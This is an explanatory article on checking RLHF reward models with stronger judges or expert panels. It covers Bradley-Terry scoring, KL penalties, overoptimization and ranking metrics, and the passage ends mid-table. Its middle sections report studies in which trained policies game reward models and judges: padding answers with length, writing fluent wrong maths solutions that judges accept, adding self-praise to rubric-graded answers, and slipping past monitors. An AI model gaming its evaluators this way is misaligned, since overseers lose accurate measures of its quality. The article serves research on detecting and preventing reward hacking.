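# Checking a Trained Reward Model with a Stronger Judge or an Expert Committee

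## What a reward model measures and why a second evaluator is used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developers then train a language model (the policy) to write answers that get high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

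A training project produces many versions of the policy because developers save copies (checkpoints) during each run and repeat the run under different settings. They eventually have to choose one version to keep. The reward model is already available and scores quickly, but training has just pushed the policy to raise those scores, and exploiting a mistake in the reward model raises them just as writing a better answer does. A developer who chooses by reward score lets such mistakes affect the choice without noticing them. One remedy is to use a second evaluator that had no part in the training. This can be a more capable language model (a strong judge), several language models whose verdicts the developer combines, or a panel of qualified people. The second evaluator judges responses to a fixed set of prompts offline, before anyone uses the model.

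### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person, or these days often another language model, preferred. The standard way to turn such pairs into a score, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that

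P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

To fit the model, developers take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs, where the loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair has a loss of 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by two points, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on the weights.

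The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 8 has no meaning by itself. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) scored the same collection of answers with eight reward models. One model's scores lay between about −0.1 and 0.4, while another's ranged from −3,000 to 5,000. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the pairs also contain no information about how scores should compare across prompts. A reward model could add ten points to every answer about cooking and fit the data equally well. Average scores for two versions of a policy are therefore comparable only if the same reward model scored both versions on the same prompts.

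A reward model's score estimates how likely the people who labelled its training pairs would be to pick one answer over another. For answers they never saw, the score is a guess based on the pairs they labelled.

### From the score to a trained policy

In the training loop the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This repeats for thousands of batches or more. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can end up a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the model they began with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximize as the average over training prompts of

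expected reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum, over all possible answers, of P · log(P/Q). For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model (Q) gives each a 50% chance, and the policy after training (P) gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the two models are swapped, it is 0.51. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the common phrase "KL distance" is only colloquial, as Lambert points out.

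The factor λ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before the run. The learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes, is another. Lambert describes teams that try several learning rates in the instruction-tuning stage before RLHF and keep the checkpoint that does best on a held-out set of evaluations. Developers face the same kind of choice in RLHF, where the reward score is an especially bad guide. A smaller λ lets the policy change more to increase its reward, so if the optimization works at all, choosing λ by reward score means choosing the smallest value tried, regardless of the quality of the answers. Choosing a checkpoint by reward score likewise favours late ones, because the training reward often keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, a failure known as overoptimization.

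### Ranking answers and ranking versions

A reward model can be used to compare two answers to the same prompt, or to compare two versions of a policy by averaging scores over many prompts. These uses are easily confused. Developers usually test a reward model on the first. They report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the preference labels.

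A judge that is more accurate on individual prompts can still be worse at ranking two versions of a model. Suppose version A gives the better answer on 55 prompts out of 100, and version B on the other 45. A judge that errs at random on 30% of prompts will on average give A the win on 52 of them (70% of 55, plus 30% of 45). This ranking is correct, though it takes a couple of thousand prompts to tell so small a margin from luck. A second judge errs on only 10 prompts in 100, each time by giving B a win that belongs to A. This judge is 90% accurate, but it wrongly ranks B ahead of A, 55 to 45.

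The ranking of versions therefore depends more on where the errors fall than on how many there are. Gera and colleagues' central argument is that a judge biased toward one system will misplace that system even if it makes very few mistakes elsewhere. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a comparison of language models that graded search results, reports a real case similar to the benign half of the example. The graders differed a good deal on individual labels but largely agreed on the order of the search systems.

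Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also found that accuracy on single answers does not always carry over to ranking models, and that automatic rankings get sharply worse when the models are of similar quality. This is a concern for anyone comparing checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are about as similar as models get.

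Razin and colleagues also point out that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the policy's answers differ a lot from the benchmark's. Benchmarks usually measure accuracy on answers that other models wrote, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts.

### A blind spot, worked through

A blind spot is a kind of fault or merit that an evaluator systematically fails to score correctly. Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores every answer at its true quality plus 0.005 points per word. Checkpoint A's answers have a quality of 7.0 and are 200 words long, so they score 7.0 + 1.0 = 8.0. Checkpoint B's answers have a quality of 6.5 and are 400 words long, so they score 6.5 + 2.0 = 8.5. A developer who chooses by reward would keep B, even though its answers are worse.

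Testing on more prompts won't help, because B adds the extra 200 words on every prompt. A larger test only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result.

Yet the same reward model may rank answers very well. The gap between two scores is the gap in quality plus 0.005 times the gap in length, in words. If one answer has 190 words and the other 210, length contributes 0.1 points, and the reward model ranks them correctly whenever they differ in quality by more than that. To overturn a half-point advantage in quality, the worse answer has to be more than 100 words longer. A test set of similar-length pairs would contain almost no such cases, so the reward model would pass. Training then produces many of them, because extra words raise the reward and the policy learns to write longer answers.

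The second evaluator can be useful even if it has the same fault to a lesser degree. Suppose a strong judge also adds points for length, at 0.001 per word. It gives A 7.2 and B 6.9, so it still ranks them correctly. At 0.0025 per word the two checkpoints tie at 7.5, and above that rate the judge ranks B above A, as the reward model does. In this example, a judge with less than half the reward model's bias is good enough, but one with the same bias is useless, however capable it is otherwise.

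Length bias is a real problem in reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between reward score and length across 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that reward gains during RLHF came largely from longer answers in the three settings they studied. They also trained policies on a reward based only on length, and this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models on later evaluations.

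If length alone earns better marks in evaluation, the evaluators probably share the reward model's bias toward length, and longer answers are probably also somewhat better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often do favour detailed answers, which tend to be long, so some of the correlation is legitimate. But *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) warns that on hard questions, human raters may favour an answer simply because it is longer. The invented example states the true quality, but in practice nobody has that number. The developer has a reference score, which is the score from an evaluator that deserves more trust than the reward model, but this score is also an estimate.

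### Win rate and Kendall's tau

One measure used to rank models is the win rate. The win rate of A against B is the number of prompts on which A's answer gets the higher score, divided by the number of prompts without a tie. If A wins 270 prompts, B wins 180 and 50 are ties, A's win rate is 270/450, or 60%. Unlike an average score, the win rate ignores the size of each win, so it can be used with evaluators that score on different scales. It still depends on the evaluator, however. Gera and colleagues found that where human voters gave a system about 80% of the wins, one large language model tended to give it more than 90%.

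The number of comparisons grows quickly when every version is compared with every other, so developers often compare each one with a single fixed opponent, the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the strongest model in the set made the worst anchor. A plausible reason is that nearly every other model loses to it, so the results barely distinguish those models from one another.

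Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. Say experts rank four models W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the reward model's order is W, Y, X, Z. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one (X and Y), so

tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Identical orders give a tau of 1 and reversed orders give −1. If the reward model had moved the worst model to the top (Z, W, X, Y), three pairs would agree and three would not, for a tau of 0. Tau doesn't show where in the order an error occurs. The order X, W, Y, Z also has a tau of 0.67, but its error is at the top, so a developer who wants only the best model would keep the wrong one.

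The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, which is easier to interpret than tau itself. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) gives this conversion for a ranking of 60 search systems, where a tau of 0.84 means that about 8% of pairs are swapped. Tau was higher, at 0.89, for the full set of 75 systems because the 15 weakest were easy to tell from the rest. A high tau across models of widely varying quality is therefore little evidence that similar models are ranked correctly.

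Tau is also coarse when there are few models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889 (two pairs wrong), two reached 0.667 (six wrong) and one reached only 0.167 (fifteen wrong). All five values were within the range expected if each judge's errors were random, so tau alone was not enough to tell whether a judge had the harmful, one-sided kind of error.

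### Forms of judge, and what they cost

The reward model described so far is the simplest form of judge. It takes an answer and outputs a number. A general language model can do the same work if the developer prompts it with instructions. It can give a score from 0 to 100, choose a label from "very bad" to "very good", or say yes or no when asked whether a response is good, with the probability of "yes" used as the score. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Because the order of the answers can affect its choice, Tan and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

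A rubric grader scores a response against a list of criteria, which are often weighted and written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles such as clarity. Developers can also fine-tune a language model for judging, or have several models debate or vote, which takes much more computation.

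The form of the judgment matters nearly as much as the model that makes it. Gera and colleagues had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two systems. Judges that gave each answer a mark or a label generally agreed with the Arena ranking better than judges that compared it with an anchor system's answer. The best judge, a language model with 72 billion parameters, reached a tau of 0.83, and a reward model with 8 billion reached 0.82. These models date from 2024, and the systems differed from each other far more than checkpoints do. Even so, a bigger judge is not always better, and a developer has to establish that the second evaluator deserves more trust than the reward model.

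The main reason not to train on a strong judge's scores from the start is the number of verdicts required. A modest run of 1,000 updates with 512 answers each needs 512,000. Lambert puts the price of a verdict from GPT-4o, by now an old model, at under a cent, and that of a human preference label at a dollar or more. At a full cent per verdict, the run costs about $5,000 in verdicts, and a search over 20 settings about $100,000. Scoring the 20 finished models on 500 prompts each takes only 10,000 verdicts, or $100. Human labels for the same comparison would cost $10,000 or more, which is feasible once or twice. A prompted judge also slows training because it often writes an explanation before its verdict, and the next update has to wait for it, whereas a scalar reward model reads the answer once.

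Some developers train against the strong judge despite the expense, and training on rubric scores from a language model has become common for tasks without a checkable answer. The policy then learns to raise its scores by whatever means work, so the developer needs another evaluator to compare the checkpoints.

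## How training makes a reward model's scores misleading

A reward model that ranks answers well before a training run can still rank the checkpoints from that run in the wrong order, because the answers it scores change even though its weights stay fixed. Developers test a reward model on answers that nobody selected by score. During training, the policy writes more of whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake, and eventually writes answers unlike any the reward model learned from.

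### Selection favours overestimates

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt. The reward model scores four of them a point too high and four a point too low, so its average error is zero. The next update makes the four overrated answers more probable because their scores are above average. If training continues until the policy writes only answers like those, the average score rises by a point but the quality stays the same.

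Real answers differ in quality as well, so part of the selection is useful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow normal distributions and the error averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

mean + (s − mean) · var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)).

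If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer that scores two points above the mean is then on average 1.6 points better than the mean, and the other 0.4 points are error.

This kind of luck exaggerates a run's progress but doesn't reverse the order of its checkpoints. In the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the highest-scoring checkpoint would still be the best choice. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall while scores rose, and they conclude that either the errors break the formula's assumptions or something else is also happening.

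### Answers unlike the training data

They suspect that the main cause is drift, in which the policy leaves the range of answers on which the reward model learned. For example, suppose answers get one point better for every 100 words up to 300 words, and one point worse for every 100 words after that. No answer in the training pairs is longer than 300 words, so the reward model learns that every 100 words adds a point, which is correct for those pairs.

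| Average length at a checkpoint | Reward score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| 400 words | 4 | 2 |
| 500 words | 5 | 1 |

A test on answers of up to 300 words would reveal no errors in this reward model, but from 300 words on, it ranks every pair of checkpoints in the wrong order. The reward doesn't show when the policy's answers reach that length.

Developers subtract the KL penalty partly to prevent this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

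### When people stopped agreeing with the reward model

The same OpenAI team ran an early test of how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before the scores become useless. They trained reward models on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts, and these models did well on ordinary tests. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But the model was biased toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

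For their main test, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. They then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With light training, labellers liked the policy's summaries more and more. With heavier training, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually approval fell as the reward score rose, so a developer would do better to pick a policy at random than by its reward score.

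An evaluator can lose its accuracy even if nobody trains against it. ROUGE, an older metric, measures the overlap between a summary and a reference text. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models trained only to imitate human summaries. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs of that kind. Accuracy figures like these therefore apply only to a given evaluator on a given set of answers, and they can stop holding when the answers change.

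### The fitted curves

Human comparisons cost too much to trace this rise and fall in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized against them, and scored the results with the gold model. Within the experiment, the gold score is the true reward by definition.

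They optimized by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward then closely followed

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

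where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger a means faster improvement at first, and a larger b means that the improvement runs out sooner.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the reinforcement learning formula gives a true reward of 5(1 − 0.3 · 1.609) = 2.59 at d = 5. The true reward peaks at 3.09 near d = 10.3, where log d = (a − b)/b. It then falls to 2.03 at d = 20, about the same as at d = 3, and to about zero at d = 28.

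Meanwhile the small reward model's own score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, although the researchers found no formula that fitted it well. A developer who saved checkpoints at d = 5, 10.3 and 20 and chose by reward score would keep the one at d = 20, the worst of the three. Kendall's tau between the reward order and the true order is −0.33 for these checkpoints. For checkpoints at d = 3, 5 and 8, all before the peak, it would be 1. The same reward model can therefore rank checkpoints perfectly or mostly in reverse, depending on which part of the run they come from.

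Larger reward models had a lower b, while the value of a hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. In the example, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises it from 3.09 to 5.02. A stopping point that suits one reward model could therefore be far too early or too late for another. The policy's size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one had less to gain.

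In these runs, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a KL penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training earlier. But at any given distance, the runs with a penalty got higher scores from the small reward model. A developer tuning λ by these scores would therefore see an improvement over an unpenalized run at the same distance, even though the true reward was the same. The researchers warn that this finding may be very sensitive to the other hyperparameters.

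The researchers also use the curve to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward rises by b · d · log k. In the example, four stages of distance 5 would give 4 × 2.59 = 10.3, compared with 2.03 for a single stage of distance 20. This calculation is optimistic, and the researchers had not tested its assumptions. Retraining also helps only with drift, because it doesn't change the a term, which includes the losses from selecting lucky errors.

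The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this raises the maximum divergence tested from about 6 to about 10. The exact shape of the curve is less certain for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates from GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work gives no explicit law for the number of preference pairs.

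The bigger reservation is that the gold model has the same architecture as the small reward models and learned from human labels that contain errors. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as true quality, so a policy appears to improve when it exploits an error that the small models learned from the gold model. The decline might start earlier if human experts were the reference. The experiment also used GPT-3 models and one family of prompts, and its authors advise caution in extending the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

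### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

A task with checkable answers doesn't require a gold model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The training judges were eight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Wang tested 12 policy-judge pairs. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". Wang trained the policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the update favoured those that scored above the group's average.

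Wang measured each judge's initial discrimination by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The depth of exploitation is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts during steps 101 to 150, rescaled so that 0 means no more than at the start and 1 means all of them. These five pairs cover most of the range:

| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | Accepted, start → step 150 | Correct, start → step 150 | Depth |
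|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang logged it. No pair's accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over repeated runs, ever rose more than 0.04 above its starting level. At step 150, accuracy was below the starting level in nine of those 11 pairs and unchanged in two, though the smallest drops could be noise. A developer who used acceptance to choose between the starting policy and the step-150 policy would have picked the later one all 11 times, without improving accuracy in any pair.

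Accuracy on the training problems was misleading too. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but it was measured on answers whose words the policy sampled at random from its own probabilities, while the held-out test took the most probable word each time. Wang checked two policies trained for 50 steps against the 3B Qwen judge and found that they had mostly become more consistent. On held-out problems, their random samples had improved by 13 and 23 percentage points, but their most probable answers had improved by only 0.4 and 3.5, which is within the noise.

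To test whether these small models could learn much from any reward in so short a run, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only and tested the results on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Its flat accuracy under the judges is therefore weak evidence against them, although a limited ability to learn doesn't explain why its accuracy fell as far as 2%.

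Judges with a higher AUC at the start were exploited less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but size predicted depth poorly across families. With the 0.5B policy, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Wang also asked whether the speed of exploitation depends on the judge itself or on its lead over the policy, but 12 pairs were too few to tell.

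The 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang and an AI assistant read looked ordinary and were all written in fluent, confident prose. Most had a faulty plan, and many of the rest had an arithmetic error. In nearly every pair, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so a check for length bias would not have revealed the problem. A Llama judge that had played no role in the training runs also accepted some of the wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges.

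The study is small. It covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe without a KL penalty, with two to four runs per pair. The policies are tiny by current standards, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. The pairs share judges and policies, so the interval around −0.69 is too narrow. Wang decided on the accuracy analysis after seeing results. The runs show how a judge's existing errors grow under training, but they don't trace the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because accuracy never clearly rose.

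### Which errors the policy finds first

A judge usually has several blind spots, and the one that looks worst may not be the one that ruins a training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) argues that a policy can learn to exploit an error only if it already occasionally produces the relevant kind of answer. The paper defines exposure as how often the policy writes such answers multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts them.

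Suppose the policy writes 256 answers in each training step. The judge wrongly accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but only 0.5% of the policy's answers are of that kind, so it earns about one undeserved reward per step. The judge accepts a second kind only 30% of the time, but 4% of the answers are of that kind, so it earns about three. The policy should learn to write the second kind first, although the judge is only a third as likely to accept each one.

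The researchers tested this with a 1.5B policy, 14 known kinds of degenerate answer and seven judges, which compared the policy's answer with the correct one. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. Exposure, which they recorded before training, correctly predicted the first exploited error in all 12. The judge's error rate alone predicted it in 6, and the policy's habits alone in 2. In six more runs, they chose the errors so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct each time.

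High accuracy on ordinary answers did not stop the policy from exploiting a judge. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979, but it also made the judge more likely to accept certain empty solutions. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so a rare reward has more influence. In a group of eight, a rewarded answer has a weight of about 2.5 in the update if it is the only one rewarded, but about 0.7 if five are. On hard problems, an empty answer that the judge wrongly rewards is often the only rewarded answer in its group. A pilot run on easy problems could therefore make a judge look safer than it is.

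Exposure predicts how the problem starts better than how it develops. In six runs, a different error later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the new error more often each time. Blocking a known error doesn't solve the problem. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the error that had dominated an earlier run, the policy adopted another within 10 to 20 steps of the original onset.

An important weakness is that the researchers had to train the bad behavior into the policy. The policy hardly ever produced it by itself, so they mixed examples into its fine-tuning data, about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3 to 4% in the six later ones. Three control runs without these examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method also needs a list of errors to look for, and nobody would have listed the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's runs.

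### Detecting the turn in a training log

Open-ended tasks graded against a rubric have no answer key to show when the score diverges from quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known error to the score. In their testbed, CHERRL, a language model grades each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature: particular words, a certain tone, a fixed format or praise of itself. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers keep the score without the bonus as a clean reference.

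They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and on health questions, with one bias at a time. In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. This divergence began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Biases took effect sooner if the irrelevant feature tended to appear in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, and it took more than 450 steps to become common in both tasks.

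Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered the model's score on an outside health benchmark. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. But some of the affected models lost little or nothing on a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers. The researchers suspect that the same tricks also worked on this evaluator, and a policy can fool the judge meant to check it.

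Since a real run has no clean score, they also tested whether an observer could find the turn from the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards alone. They built a language-model agent that could open any part of the log, compare early answers with late ones and run its own statistics. It found the turn in all six runs. The best version of the agent placed it within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the bias grew gradually. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the turn in three of the six runs. Showing one of them the training reward didn't help. A shortcut such as a standard closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer and stands out only when later answers all have it.

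These were easy cases in some respects. Each run had a single artificial bias, whereas real judges have many that overlap. The clean score also came from a language model with its own biases. All six runs contained a turn, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. Finding the turn also doesn't determine which checkpoint to keep. In 33 of Wang's 42 judge-trained runs on maths problems, the judge was accepting far more wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked, so a developer who stopped at the first sign of exploitation would have stopped before that peak.

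## What test scores reveal about a reward model's ranking

A developer who wants to skip the second evaluator needs another reason to trust the reward model, and a good score on a public benchmark is the easiest to find. Several research groups have compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of the policies trained against them. Low scores identify bad reward models, but among reasonably good ones, the score is a poor guide to which will train the best policy. The benchmarks also don't test whether a reward model can rank the checkpoints of a policy that has trained against it.

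### How benchmarks compute accuracy

To measure pairwise accuracy, a benchmark needs a fixed set of prompts with answers sorted into better and worse. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use both people and programs to sort the answers in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people voted between the answers of 20 language models. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Each of these prompts has 32 answers from a single model, so the reward model has to tell apart answers of similar style, as it does in training.

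Choosing the better of two answers is an easy test because guessing is right half the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A model that beats each wrong answer 80% of the time would get 0.8³, or 51%, of these questions right if its errors were independent. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The best model scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with exact constraints, such as answering without the letter "u".

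A reward model's average accuracy can also hide a kind of pair that it nearly always gets wrong. Frick and colleagues tested a mock reward model that always prefers the longer answer. It agreed with the human votes on 59.8% of pairs, slightly more than a real reward model with 340 billion parameters (59.3%). On the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the mock model agreed with them only 6.1% of the time.

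Real reward models had milder versions of the same problem. Starling-RM-34B agreed with people on 62.9% of all pairs but on 39.2% of those where people preferred the shorter answer. The most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B, fell from 66.6% to 55.8%. Language-model judges also did worse on these pairs, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 67.3% to 52.3%. Some drop is reasonable, since people usually prefer the longer answer and length is a useful clue. But if a policy's answers are getting longer during training, accuracy on these pairs is more informative than accuracy on all pairs.

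Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, though that size affects both training and average scores. A benchmark contains none of the answers the policy will write late in a run, so accuracy measured before the run doesn't show when overoptimization will begin.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and then optimized a policy against each one. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, which defines true quality, and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, giving 90 combinations.

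For each combination, they computed

(gold score after training on the substitute − gold score before) / (gold score after training on the gold model − gold score before).

Suppose the policy starts with a gold score of 2. Training on the gold model would raise the score to 6, but training on the substitute raises it only to 5. The ratio of actual to possible improvement is therefore 3/4. A negative ratio means training made the policy worse.

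More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. Kendall's tau between accuracy and this ratio was 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and 0.47 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A developer who picked the more accurate of two reward models would get the worse policy about 17% of the time with best-of-n and 27% of the time with PPO. Reward models of nearly equal accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

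These reward models differed only in how much random noise their labels contained. Reward models on the market also differ in size, training data and the language model they started from, so accuracy may predict even less about them. The researchers also ran PPO without a KL penalty, which gave the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model's errors than most developers would allow.

Why isn't accuracy enough? In the simple case from the previous section, where the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, it would be. Let f be the fraction of an answer's apparent advantage that is real, var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)). For two random answers to the same prompt,

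accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π.

A reward model with 85% accuracy then has an f of about 0.8, and one with 70% accuracy has an f of about 0.35. If every reward model followed this curve, a developer could look up the expected loss from accuracy alone. But some of Wen and colleagues' reward models were far from it. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as those tested with the first gold model. The reward models far from the curve must have made errors that were not just independent noise, which accuracy doesn't show because it counts every error the same.

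The researchers also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Using five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the result for PPO, from 0.64 to 0.67. With the number of human comparisons held fixed, extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

The choice of answers made more difference. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO improves the policy further and the reward model then has to distinguish between good answers. A developer who builds a private test should therefore include some answers better than those the current policy usually writes.

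### Nine reward models put to a public vote

Wen and colleagues used a reward model to define true quality, whereas Frick and colleagues used human judgments. They took nine popular reward models that had done well on RewardBench and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with another of the 16, chosen at random by rank. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the other.

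The nine policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and users saw their names only after voting. The policies and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes in total. The table shows the resulting Arena scores beside two measures from the benchmark's human votes. Tau compares each reward model's ranking of the benchmark's 20 language models with the human ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Tau over 20 models | Arena score of the trained policy |
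|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
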